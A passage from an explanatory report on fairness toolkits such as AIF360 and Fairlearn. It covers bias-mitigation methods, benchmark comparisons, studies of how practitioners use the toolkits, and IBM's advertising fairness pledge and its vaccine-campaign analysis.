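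The method is mathematically guaranteed to produce a model whose error on new applicants from the same population is close to the lowest possible under the fairness condition. The possible excess gap between groups also shrinks as the groups get larger. For most types of model, it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of group size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The guarantee doesn't cover calibration or predictive parity, because those conditions depend on the model's own decisions in a way the method can't handle.

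**Adversarial debiasing** also works during training but has no explicit list of conditions. It trains two models together: one predicts the label, and the other, the adversary, predicts each person's protected attribute from the first model's predictions. Training adjusts the first model to predict the label accurately while making the adversary less accurate. If the adversary does no better than guessing, the first model's predictions contain no information about the attribute that the adversary can use.

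### After training: a separate threshold for each group

Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a method that sets a separate score threshold for each group. For each group, it tries every possible threshold and records the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). A very low threshold passes everyone, so both rates are 1, and a very high one passes nobody, so both are 0.

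Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so one suitable threshold per group is enough. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and moving a threshold changes both rates at once. The program can therefore also assign applicants within a group at random to one of two thresholds. It finds the combinations of rates that every group can reach and picks the one with the fewest errors.

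If the hiring screen gives only "pass" or "fail", randomly changing its decisions can't improve the men's results, so the program has to raise the women's lower FPR to match the men's. It randomly rejects 3.2% of the women who had passed and passes 12.8% of those who had failed. On average, 24 qualified women still pass, but the number of unqualified women who pass rises from 6 to 14, and the screen's accuracy for women falls from 88% to 80%, the same as for men.

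Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that exact equality can require such lotteries for every group but one. In their example, allowing a gap of five points between groups made the lotteries unnecessary.

Group thresholds also require the employer to know and use each applicant's sex or race when making a decision. Agarwal and colleagues count this as a drawback because the information may be missing. For hiring tests, the larger obstacle is the 1991 ban on separate cutoffs by race or sex. A lottery that applies only to women would conflict with that ban too.

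Reweighing and the reductions method can avoid this problem because they need the protected attribute only in past records, so no applicant faces a cutoff that depends on their recorded sex. It is less clear how a court would treat a model trained on sex-based weights. An employer would still have to defend a deliberate decision to take sex into account.

### How the methods compare

Bellamy and colleagues ran the first tests of AIF360 themselves, on three public datasets: Adult (census incomes), COMPAS (criminal records) and German Credit. They split each dataset at random 25 times into training, validation and test records. On the Adult data, reweighing and optimised pre-processing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy, while the two equalised-odds methods had little effect on either. The fairness metrics varied from split to split far more than accuracy did, and German Credit,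 with 1,000 records, had the widest spread.

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark that varied which records were used for training and which for testing. They found that the fairness algorithms were sensitive to those changes, and concluded that the algorithms may be "more brittle than previously thought".

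Small test sets explain part of the problem. If 30% of German Credit goes into the test set, that is 300 people. Suppose 90 of them belong to the smaller group and the model approves 70% of each group in the long run. Chance alone can then produce a gap of up to about 11 points in either direction, which is more than the 10 points that AIF360 treats as fair. A method can therefore look fair on one split and unfair on the next even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

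The largest test of the AIF360 methods came from University College London and King's College London. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods. They ran 15 through AIF360, counting variants of the same algorithm separately, and took the other two from software-engineering research. They used five datasets, some with more than one protected attribute, which gave eight tasks. For each task they trained seven kinds of model, including four neural networks. They tested 938 combinations of method, task and model, repeating each one 50 times with a new random split of the data.

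Fairness improved by a statistically significant amount in 46% of cases, averaged over four metrics. The share was 59% for the statistical parity difference, 52% for the equal opportunity difference, 50% for the average odds difference and 24% for the difference in overall error rates, which the methods mostly do not target. Without that last metric, the average is about 54%.

The methods also caused a significant drop in prediction quality in 53% of cases on average across 11 measures, and accuracy fell in 66%. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers often check one or two measures and miss declines in others. In their example, an advertiser with a fixed budget who wants to reach low-income users cares about precision, meaning the share of people the model labels low-income who actually are. Earlier studies on the Adult data had not measured it.

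A drop in accuracy might be acceptable if it narrows the gap between groups, so Chen and colleagues compared each method with a crude alternative. They replaced a random share of the original model's predictions, from 10% to 100%, with the most common outcome. Replacing every prediction removes the gap but makes the model useless, so any serious method should do better than this alternative. On average, 25% of the mitigation methods' results were worse than the original model on both fairness and prediction quality.

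Reweighing did best on this test. In 77% of its results, it either improved both fairness and prediction quality or reduced the gap with a better trade-off than the crude alternative, though 12% were worse on both measures. Chen and colleagues suggest that it does well because it doesn't change features or labels and so adds no noise. One version of calibrated equalised odds, a post-processing method, was worse on both measures in 68% of its results. Learning fair representations improved fairness more often than any other method, in 71% of cases, but it also caused a large drop in prediction quality in 89%.

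No method was best on every dataset. Optimised pre-processing gave the best trade-off in 77% of comparisons on COMPAS when sex was the protected attribute, but in none on Adult or German Credit. Results also depended on the metric. A post-processing method tuned to the statistical parity difference worsened both that metric and accuracy in 1.3% of its results, but worsened both the average odds difference and accuracy in 22.6%. The methods did worst on the most imbalanced dataset, a bank's marketing campaign in which 87% of customers did not subscribe, and advertising data are even more imbalanced.

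These figures come from methods run mostly with standard settings. A careful data scientist would try several methods on validation data and keep the best, and would probably do better than 46%. Chen and colleagues also counted an improvement whenever the average over 50 runs shifted significantly, so an employer who trains a single model may not see that improvement.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with reweighing and with group thresholds on four datasets, using 75% of the records for training and 25% for testing. Reweighing often left a substantial gap between groups. Group thresholds removed nearly all of the gap but sometimes caused more errors than the reductions method did at a similar gap.

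Cruz and Hardt argue that comparisons of this kind put thresholds at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers usually forced the thresholds to equalise error rates exactly, while competing methods could leave a small gap and keep more accuracy. Researchers also often compared methods built on different base models, so a method could look better because its base model was stronger.

To correct for the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of the threshold method that accepts any tolerance. For the second, they invented "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and chooses new group thresholds purely for accuracy. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They can then pick the most accurate set of scores, apply fairness thresholds to it and compare the result with everything else.

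They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey and had between 0.6 million and 2.3 million rows each. On each of these five, they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, each with randomly chosen settings. They compared error rates across four racial groups.

In every test, applying thresholds to the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of tolerance, within the margin of error. The reductions method was among the best of the other methods but took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method. Those methods helped by producing better scores, and thresholds could then reduce the disparity.

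Hardt co-invented the threshold method, so he has a stake in the result, but the code and detailed results are public. Theory also supports the finding. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, thresholds on those scores give close to the best possible fair decisions. Models built from decision trees often make such predictions on tabular data like these. The experiments covered only error-rate gaps, so they don't show that thresholds are the best way to equalise selection rates, which the four-fifths rule compares.

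The result also helps explain why thresholds fared poorly in the AIF360 studies. AIF360's equalised-odds method flips decisions at random until the error rates match, as in the hiring example. Chen and colleagues found it one of the most damaging methods for prediction quality. Cruz and Hardt instead worked from the model's scores and let error rates differ within a tolerance, an option they said popular software packages lacked.

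Employers can't lawfully use the method that performs best on test data to set different cutoffs on hiring tests by race or sex. The other results also need careful interpretation, because Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the protected attribute at decision time to keep the comparison even. An employer that left the attribute out could expect a different trade-off between errors and gaps between groups.

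Newer benchmarks have not settled which kind of method is best. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the common view that in-processing typically gives the best balance between accuracy and fairness. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports a different result for models trained on synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records while protecting people's privacy. In that setting, post-processing reduced gaps most consistently and in-processing helped less. Reweighing was the most reliable pre-processing method, consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings. The paper advises against learning fair representations when accuracy matters most.

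*FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods, warns that minor changes in data preparation and splitting can significantly alter test results. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces a common framework, built on AIF360, for testing pre-processing methods because the field had no standard one.

Mitigation methods can also shrink the gap between groups by making results worse for some or all of them. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a study of image and text models in which mitigation methods harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off, and another study, on images, in which they made performance worse for every group. A metric that measures only the difference between groups would show an improvement in both cases.

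### A real job-ad campaign

None of the datasets in these comparisons records who saw an online ad. *FairJob* (Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone, 2024) introduces one that does. The data come from a five-month campaign for job ads at Criteo, an advertising technology company that places ads on other companies' websites. Each of the 1,072,226 rows records one job ad shown to one user, whether the user clicked, and whether the job was senior. The dataset covers about 30,000 users and 57,000 jobs, with 7,489 clicks, a click rate of 0.7%. Criteo disguised the features and released only a sample to protect users and its business.

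Criteo does not know its users' gender, so the researchers built a proxy from shopping behaviour. They labelled about 40% of products as male or female, using information from the client or the product's category. They then assigned each user the gender of most of the labelled products that user had interacted with. A woman who mainly shops for her sons could therefore be counted as a man. Vladimirova and colleagues say they can't check how often the proxy is right.

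The data contained gender gaps before any model predicted a click. Women, as identified by this proxy, make up 53.6% of internet users but 39.2% of the people in the job campaign. In the released sample, 69% of the ads shown to men were for senior jobs, compared with 64% of those shown to women. Women who saw senior ads clicked on them about as often as men did (0.76% versus 0.72%). The sampling was uneven, and Vladimirova and colleagues caution against generalizing from these figures.

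The first experiment left the gender proxy out of a model built with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The gap is the difference between men and women in the average predicted chance of clicking on a senior ad. AUC measures prediction quality as the probability that the model scores a clicked ad above an ignored one, so random ordering gives 0.5. Removing the proxy reduced the gap from 0.0032 to 0.0028 and the AUC from 0.762 to 0.758. Predictions were therefore only slightly worse, but the gap closed by only about a seventh.

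They tested only one mitigation method, a penalty during training, and applied it to logistic regression, a simpler kind of model. A multiplier sets how heavily a gap between the groups counts against the model, and they tried values from 0.1 to 5. The gap shrank, but log loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from what happened, got worse. Over the settings they plotted, the gap ranged from roughly 0.010 to 0.001, the log loss from 0.10 to 0.56, and the AUC from 0.76 to 0.56, which is little better than random ordering.

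At moderate penalties, with multipliers of 0.5 and 1, the researchers found slight gains on two measures of how well the model ranked the ads within a banner. They take this as a sign that fairness need not always reduce performance. But advertising companies also use the predicted probabilities to decide how much to bid, and even the uncorrected models estimated these poorly. Predicting a 0.7% chance of a click for every ad would have given a log loss of about 0.04, while the XGBoost models scored between 0.05 and 0.06 (lower is better). The researchers had given the rare clicks extra weight in training, which tends to inflate the predicted chance of a click.

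Vladimirova and colleagues did not test reweighing, the reductions method or group thresholds, so FairJob does not yet show how the main toolkit methods would perform on job ads. They also did not run a corrected model live to see who would be shown the ads. Even a perfect correction of the click model would not change who is in a campaign, because the model is used only to choose among ads for people already in it. As they note, predictions can be fair within a campaign while women are less likely than men to be in it.

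### Why results on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit say little about hiring

The Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets recur throughout this research. They became standard because they are public, small and easy to load, and AIF360 includes all three. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 90% of fairness papers use no more than three datasets.

The **Adult** dataset comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the data, 31% of men and 11% of women did. Nobody uses this prediction to make decisions, so a woman gains nothing when the model labels her a high earner. An algorithm that equalises the predicted rates improves the fairness metric by predicting incomes that people did not have. Testing on Adult can show whether the code works, but it can't show whether the algorithm would make anyone better off.

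**COMPAS** has the opposite problem, because it covers real decisions but its records are poor. Cruz and Hardt left it out of their experiments, citing biased measurement and features that leak information about the outcome being predicted. They also left out **German Credit**, which has 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975 and coding errors that make it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. Fairness tests, including those of Chen and colleagues, still use sex as one of the dataset's two standard protected attributes, so part of the evidence on closing gender gaps comes from unreliable data on gender.

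Newer datasets solve some of these problems. The census files that Cruz and Hardt used are recent and have millions of rows, but the tasks, such as predicting commuting time or whether someone moved house, still don't involve decisions about anyone. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) pairs 44 datasets with protected attributes in 136 combinations, so that researchers can test a method on more than the same few tables and see where it fails. It starts from the premise that results differ considerably between datasets and depend on how researchers prepare them.

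More data would not solve the problem of wrong labels. Benchmarks score a corrected model against the same records that may have made the original model unfair. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that past managers wrongly rated 20 qualified women as unqualified. If a corrected screen passed 10 of them, it would be right each time, but the benchmark would count 10 errors, which would look like accuracy lost to the fairness correction. Part of the accuracy loss in these studies may come from wrong labels, and on most datasets there is no way to tell how much.

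*ABCFair* (2024) avoids this problem by using a dataset with two labels for each student, a guess by human judges about how the student would do at school and how the student actually did. The benchmark trains models on the guesses and tests them on the actual results. Employers seldom have equivalent data, because they learn how the people they hired performed but almost nothing about how the people they rejected would have done.

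Random splitting also makes the test easier than real use, because the training and test records come from the same population. A hiring model learns from past applicants and scores future ones, who may differ after a recruitment drive or a change in the job market. *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift* (2023) split Adult, COMPAS and German Credit so that the training and test sets differed, and ran four AIF360 methods on them. The methods had trouble keeping predictions fair after the shift. On one split of German Credit, the reductions method produced uninformative predictions, and adversarial debiasing was one of two methods that did not keep the groups even.

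Chen and colleagues write that testing the methods on deployed systems would be valuable, but they could not do so because companies rarely release the code and data of software that makes decisions about people.

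## What do people do with the toolkits in practice?

Tests on public datasets show what the algorithms can do when researchers run them carefully. To learn how other people use the toolkits, researchers have searched public code for calls to them, and have interviewed and observed people who build models at work.

### Practitioners meet the toolkits

Lee and Singh (2021), in *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, compared six prominent toolkits with the needs of industry practitioners, which they gathered through a focus group, interviews and an anonymous survey. *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Thirunahari's short summary of their paper, lists the gaps they found: compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools, inadequate documentation and an unmet demand for more complex algorithms. Lee and Singh rated AIF360 and Fairlearn among the most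 useful and best documented.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) chose those two toolkits for *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, a study in which they watched practitioners use them. They looked for people who had run into fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Of the 41 who responded, 11 completed the study. These participants worked in finance, legal technology, retail, the public sector and other fields, and averaged three years of machine learning experience.

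Each participant received data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools and spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict their performance, so that teachers could direct tutoring to those who needed it. In a one-hour interview afterwards, participants explored Fairlearn and AIF360 for half an hour, then picked one and tried to apply it to their model while thinking aloud.

Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to deal with bias by removing or ignoring columns such as sex or address. "To make the model fair, I'd rather just remove it before training," one said. None of the seven considered whether other columns might act as proxies. In the Criteo job-ad data, leaving out the gender variable closed only about a seventh of the gap.

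Some participants changed the problem to suit the toolkits. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category when they saw that both toolkits offer more for that kind of model. The switch loses information, because a yes-or-no answer puts a pupil just below the cutoff in the same group as one who is failing badly. Only two participants objected to letting the toolkit determine the type of model.

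Most participants copied their code straight from the toolkits' tutorials and documentation. Only one tried to work out what the choice of metric or protected attribute would mean. In effect, whoever wrote the tutorial chose the metric. The invented hiring screen described earlier would look fair to someone who copied a tutorial on equal opportunity but unfair to someone who copied one on the impact ratio.

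Participants doubted that people would take more care at work than in a half-hour session, which encourages shortcuts. A survey that Deng and colleagues ran alongside the interviews supports them. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 completed at least one section and 21 completed everything, so the number of respondents varies by question. Fourteen of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness, while 15 said it had none and 11 weren't sure. Twenty-two of 24 said stakeholder demand mattered when they decided whether to test for fairness.

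When asked why they would explore a toolkit, 32 of 39 respondents chose learning about fairness concepts and terms. Practitioners also needed help explaining results to colleagues who don't write code. Six of the 11 interviewees praised a Fairlearn dashboard that displayed results visually, but the Fairlearn team has since stopped developing it.

### Reflection or box-ticking

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied whether toolkits make practitioners think harder about harm or lead them to treat fairness as a checklist. They interviewed 30 people, of whom 11 already knew Fairlearn, nine knew AIF360 and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. Everyone worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten novices then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second, similar task,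 predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

In the first task, the novices did not naturally think about fairness. In the second, they discussed how their model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and began to consider remedies. The experienced users mainly used toolkits to speed up their fairness work and to explain it to colleagues on the business side.

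But 12 of the 30 used the toolkits uncritically: six of the ten novices, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. They ran every available metric without considering what each one meant, or declared a model satisfactory once a few metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. Users who run every metric still have to decide which ones matter, because the metrics usually conflict.

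The choice of toolkit made no notable difference to how people thought about harm. Contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams seemed to matter more. All ten participants with regular contact of this kind judged metrics by the use case, whereas seven of the ten novices looked at all the metrics without reflecting on their meaning. Neither toolkit appeared to affect whether people considered wider harms, such as those from building the system at all.

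The novices' improvement may not be due to the toolkits alone. No comparison group did the second task without a tutorial, and the interviewers asked everyone about harms along the way. One novice said the conversation had changed their view more than the toolkit had. Balayn and colleagues also relied on unpaid volunteers and recruited partly through the toolkits' own chat channels, so the participants were probably more interested in fairness than most practitioners are.

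### What public code shows

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that use any of 13 fairness libraries. In March 2025 they found 1,885 candidate projects. They discarded those that only mentioned a library, imported it without using it or used unrelated software with the same name, along with real-world projects that had a single contributor. The remaining 204 had uses ranging from learning exercises to legal, business and healthcare decisions.

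About two-thirds of the 204 repositories applied a library to the data, 63% used one around model training, and 43% applied one to the finished model's outputs. Most used a library at more than one stage. Developers who tried to reduce a gap most often used in-processing methods. Some uses had little to do with fairness. For example, one repository in the data group called only a helper function that converts files.

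Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 posts from the libraries' GitHub pages, where users and developers report problems. Many concerned bugs and installation. Others came from people unsure what fairness meant in their setting, which method to follow or how to check the result after applying a mitigation algorithm. The interview studies found the same difficulties.

Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, in *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, ran a similar search in the same month, covering seven toolkits but looking only for practical projects. They sorted 1,096 candidate repositories by hand. Nearly half were code for reproducing research papers (275) or academic and teaching material (258). Only 31 looked like real applications of a model, and 20 remained after they removed copies and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation. Their stricter definition explains most of the difference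 from the 204 that Das and colleagues counted.

The 20 projects contained 106 calls to fairness functions, of which 99 measured or charted a gap and seven ran a mitigation algorithm. Fifty calls used Fairlearn's metrics. Another 27 used AIF360's metrics for scikit-learn, the standard Python library for building models, and seven used AIF360's original metrics module. This is consistent with what practitioners told Deng and colleagues. Ten of the 11 said a toolkit must fit into their existing workflow, and eight remarked on how closely Fairlearn resembles scikit-learn.

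Mitigation algorithms appeared in only four projects over the projects' full history. Developers added them one to two years after the metrics and kept them for a median of 140 days, compared with about 620 days for the metrics. They rarely changed the metric code after adding it, so Cannavale and colleagues call the pattern "set-and-forget". However, the time metrics stayed in the code is weak evidence of regular checking, because the study counted a call until someone deleted it, whether or not anyone still ran it.

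The sample may also include fewer real applications than it appears to. Of the 20 projects, 19 had no more than two stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". The exception was KServe, a platform for running models, with 4,099. Ten projects had their entire recorded history between September and December 2024, about one university term. Two of those ten appear to have course codes in their names, one followed by "Fall2024". Several of the projects are therefore probably coursework. None of the 20 dealt with hiring or advertising; their subjects included finance, health, air quality and entertainment.

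Public code can't show how often firms use the toolkits, because employers and hiring-software vendors usually keep their models in private repositories, which neither search could reach. Both searches covered only Python libraries, so they missed LinkedIn's toolkit, and neither covered SageMaker Clarify, Amazon's commercial service. Firms may also write their own checks. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, 19 respondents said they would rather build or extend their own tools. A company might therefore test its models thoroughly without using AIF360, or use it and ignore the results. Even a complete count of private code would not show whether the toolkits changed who got job interviews.

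### Are the toolkits still maintained?

A toolkit that nobody updates eventually stops working with newer versions of the software around it. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) analysed 61 fairness projects on GitHub, although their abstract gives the number as 50. They classified the projects using a model trained on about 1,000 repositories that earlier researchers had labelled by maintenance status. The model classified 32% as active and 63% as inactive, and the owners had formally archived the other 5%. More than half of the projects became inactive within three years.

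Industry projects generally received more contributions than academic or individual ones. Active projects also had significantly more contributors than inactive ones, which suggests that a toolkit is vulnerable when it depends on one or two people. This could matter to an employer that uses a toolkit in its hiring process and needs the same calculation to work several years later.

AIF360 and Fairlearn both appear among the active projects in that analysis, but AIF360 has slowed down. As of 18 February 2025, its latest release was version 0.6.1, from 8 April 2024, according to RepositoryStats (2025), a site that tracks GitHub projects. The project had 149 open issues, 104 closed ones and 56 proposed code changes awaiting a decision. Its developers had updated the main code 96 times since January 2022, fewer than three times a month. Fairlearn's contributors proposed changes at a steady rate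 each year through 2024, according to Mim and colleagues.

Many newer hiring and advertising products use language models, which generate text, but few fairness tools were ready for them. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025), by the same research group, examined what 62 tools can do. It found that 52 work with classification models and only ten support language models or other text processing. Most of the tools are general-purpose. The specialised ones cover healthcare, energy management, online news, GPT models and word embeddings (numerical representations of words), and the paper lists none specialised for hiring or advertising.

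AIF360 and Fairlearn can still help with a language model if its output is a decision about a person. For example, an employer that has a chatbot label each résumé "invite" or "reject" could load the labels and the applicants' sex into either toolkit to get an impact ratio. To assess free text, such as the wording of a job ad, the user would first have to turn it into a score or a category. Reducing bias is harder still, because an employer that rents a language model from another company could usually adjust only the model's outputs.

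### Do the toolkits help firms look fair?

Some critics argue that toolkits enable ethics-washing, in which a firm displays concern for fairness without changing whom it hires or who sees its ads. Running a metric takes little effort, and because the metrics conflict, a firm can often find one that makes its model look good. The software does not require the firm to publish the other results or act on them.

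"Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox," one participant told Balayn and colleagues. More than half of the participants with more fairness experience had concerns about toolkits, including that they could narrow people's thinking or encourage purely technical fixes. A respondent to the survey by Deng and colleagues wanted toolkits to produce scorecards for customers and investors. Such scorecards could be used to hold a firm to account or to market it, depending on who chooses the metrics.

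Another criticism concerns who toolkit makers expect to do the work. According to the University of Auckland's summary of *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong and colleagues reviewed a range of AI ethics toolkits, including AIF360. They asked how the makers use the language of ethics to justify the toolkits, who the makers think should address ethical problems, and what they think that work involves. They then suggested next steps for designers based on the omissions they found.

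AIF360 and Fairlearn are designed for people who write Python. These users can calculate an impact ratio but often have no authority to drop a screening test, change the job requirements or delay a product. Several of the people Balayn and colleagues interviewed said that whether they dealt with harms depended on money, dedicated time and support from their organisation, none of which a toolkit provides.

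The evidence for ethics-washing is indirect. None of these studies documented a firm publishing a flattering metric while ignoring a worse one. Busy people who mean well would also be likely to copy tutorial code and never revisit their metrics. The 99 calls out of 106 that measured models don't prove much about motives either, since measuring a model is easier than correcting it, and Chen and colleagues found that mitigation algorithms often reduce a model's accuracy.

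Defenders of the toolkits reply that a firm can't deliberately narrow a gap it has never measured. The novices began to discuss unfair outputs after a tutorial, which supports this argument, although the interviewers' questions were partly responsible for the change. One participant told Balayn and colleagues that the toolkits' biggest benefit was making people realise how difficult fairness is.

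The makers, including Weerts and colleagues for Fairlearn, also warn against treating fairness as purely technical. According to Deng and colleagues, IBM advises using AIF360 only in a very limited setting, for problems of allocation or risk assessment with well-defined protected attributes. Choosing which applicants to interview fits that description better than writing a job ad does.

Users who go straight to the example code miss warnings in the documentation, so Deng and colleagues suggest that toolkits display them when a user is about to make a common mistake. For example, if a user deleted the sex column and did nothing else, a message could explain that other columns can act as proxies for sex.

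Measurement leads to change only if someone with authority responds to a bad result, and outside pressure affects whether anyone measures. In the survey, nearly everyone who answered the question said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to measure. The federal retreat from disparate impact gives US employers one less reason to test their hiring models, though some states and cities still require bias audits.

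## What did IBM promise advertisers, and what did its own data show?

In June 2022 IBM tried to build outside demand for fairness testing in advertising with a public pledge and a version of AIF360 for marketers.

### The toolkit and the pledge

IBM (2022) launched the Advertising Toolkit for AI Fairness 360 on 20 June at Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's annual festival. The free, open-source toolkit included 75 fairness metrics, 13 mitigation algorithms, a playbook and sample code.

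The algorithms listed in IBM's *Advertising Playbook for AI Fairness 360* are AIF360's general ones. Four act before training, six during it and three afterwards, and they include reweighing, the reductions method and equalised-odds post-processing. The new material was mainly guidance: an introduction to bias for marketing staff, advice for data scientists on choosing a metric, and a worked example on click data.

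Seven organisations announced their commitment that day: IBM, Delta Air Lines, the advertising group WPP, WPP's media agency Mindshare, the trade bodies 4As and IAB, and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service campaigns. CMO's *Companies commit to mitigating AI bias in advertising technology* also lists Kellogg's, MediaMath, dentsu, Publicis Groupe and The Female Quotient. Signatories of the Advertising Fairness Pledge promised to get the facts about bias in advertising technology, explore its impact on campaigns and advocate for fairness. They did not promise to publish results or change who sees their ads.

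Several signatories had already worked with IBM on the subject. The Ad Council supplied the campaign that IBM studied, and the 4As helped release the findings. An IBM advertising executive chaired the group that wrote the IAB's guide *Understanding Bias in AI for Marketing* (2021). The IAB also had a defensive motive. Its executive Sheryl Goldstein said in AdExchanger's *Is Your Media Plan Biased?* that widespread bias would probably provoke government action if the industry did not deal with it first.

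IBM worded most of its promises cautiously. The first two quotations in the table below come from the launch announcement, and the last two come from *Changing the narrative on bias in advertising*, IBM's January 2022 white paper on the study behind the toolkit.

| Promise | What the toolkit calculates | IBM's wording | What IBM had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bias | Gaps between groups in logged clicks and predictions | Users "may gain a better understanding" of bias in their campaigns | Gaps in one past campaign |
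| Reducing bias | Adjusted data, models or predictions | The toolkit can "help identify and mitigate biases" | Adjusted predictions for that campaign, after it ended |
| Fairer reach | Nothing about people who never saw the ad | The metrics suggested that mitigation "would foster broader, fairer exposure" | No change in who saw an ad |
| Better results | Nothing about sales under a corrected model | Mitigation "may positively impact campaign performance" | No live test |

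IBM makes the commercial case in the playbook with a diagram. A biased model brings 1,000 sales from women and 100 from men, while an unbiased one brings 900 and 500, so total sales rise from 1,100 to 1,400. IBM notes under the diagram that it is illustrative and does not show actual results.

Some of IBM's partners described its research less carefully. The 4As told its members that the research had found unwanted bias to be "prevalent" in advertising and AI to be "an effective tool" against it, but the research covered only one part of one campaign.

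### The vaccine campaign

The campaign, "It's Up to You", encouraged people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines to look for answers to their questions. IBM analysed a single scheduled run of the ads, with 10 million impressions. The ads ran on The Weather Channel's properties, which IBM then owned, and on other sites through automated buying.

The flight used IBM's Watson Advertising Accelerator to select the ad creative. The software assembled the ads from interchangeable parts and delivered more than 108 versions. The Ad Council had chosen the audience by age and by whether people lived in liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning areas.

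After the ads ran, IBM's team combined the log files from the advertising systems into one dataset with more than 12,000 features. They identified 250 proxy characteristics, such as home ownership and home value, which can indicate income. Then they searched for groups with unusual click-through rates and calculated impact ratios.

The gaps the team found went beyond age and politics. The model's predictions favoured women and older people and disadvantaged people with less education, though the Ad Council had not targeted by sex or education. IBM's explanation is that the model can react to signals other than the targeting settings, but the team wrote that there was "no clarity on what drove this bias". Robert Redmond, IBM's head of AI ad product design, told Marketing Brew that the question had become what else in the campaign they were missing (Barwick, 2022).

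The white paper reports an impact ratio of 32.7 for people aged 55–64, but elsewhere it gives the favoured group as people aged 45–65. IBM does not give the number of people or clicks behind the ratio, or say whether it compares actual or predicted clicks. VentureBeat reported that women aged 45–65 had clicked 32 times more than average. The white paper does not support this, because its ratio covers both sexes and compares the age group with other viewers, not with the average.

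Rare clicks also make the ratio unstable. IBM puts the chance of a conversion below 0.01%, especially in the groups it had identified, so 100,000 impressions would bring fewer than ten clicks. At numbers that small, a ratio of 32.7 would rise to 49 if the comparison group had two clicks instead of three.

The model's predictions may also have been partly accurate. Older people faced a higher risk from COVID-19, so they may have been more interested in an ad about vaccines. If they did click more, the gap would reflect interest as well as any error. Separating the two requires both actual and predicted clicks for each group, and the white paper does not include those figures.

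The team then tried to reduce the gaps. They had no live access to the prediction model, even though it was part of an IBM product, so they adjusted the probabilities recorded in the logs. The logs at first had too few clicks for the mitigation algorithm to learn from, so the team discarded non-converters until each group had nearly as many converters as non-converters.

Data scientists often trim data this way when events are rare, but the resulting scores no longer match real click rates. For example, if a group has 100 clicks in a million impressions, trimming leaves about 200 records, half of them clicks. A score of 0.5 on the trimmed data then corresponds to a real chance of about 0.01%. If the team trimmed each group separately, as IBM's description suggests, click rates in the trimmed data would also be about equal across groups before any algorithm ran. IBM does not say whether the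 team measured the results on the trimmed data or on the full log, and gives no impact ratios from before and after mitigation.

IBM also reports that when the team corrected for education and political affiliation, a group defined by religion improved by "several disparate impact points" as a side benefit. In the white paper, IBM calls for more testing to see whether this would happen elsewhere.

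This design can show that one campaign's logs contained gaps between groups and that an algorithm can narrow those gaps in recorded predictions, but not that a corrected model would have brought more people with less education to the vaccine information. To test that, IBM would have had to run the original and corrected models side by side on randomly assigned viewers. In January 2022, Redmond told AdExchanger that the plan was to expand the work to campaigns that were still running (*IBM Watson Advertising And The 4A's Investigate How AI Can Be Used*).

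### How subset scanning finds a group

An advertiser can't check every combination of hundreds of characteristics by hand. The playbook recommends multi-dimensional subset scanning, which automatically searches for the group where a model's predictions are furthest from actual outcomes.

The toolkit's sample notebook scans nine columns of data: education, parenthood, home ownership, gender, age, income, area, politics and religion. A subgroup is any choice of one or more values from each column, such as "women or unknown gender, aged 18–24 or 25–34, urban". A column with five values allows 31 choices. The first seven columns alone allow 287,091 subgroups.

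For each subgroup S, the scan compares two explanations of the data. In the first, the model's predicted probabilities, p, are correct. In the second, the true odds of a click are q times the predicted odds for everyone in the subgroup. The score measures how much better the second explanation fits, using the best value of q:

score(S) = max over q of [ln(q) × (actual clicks in S) − Σ ln(1 − p + q × p)]

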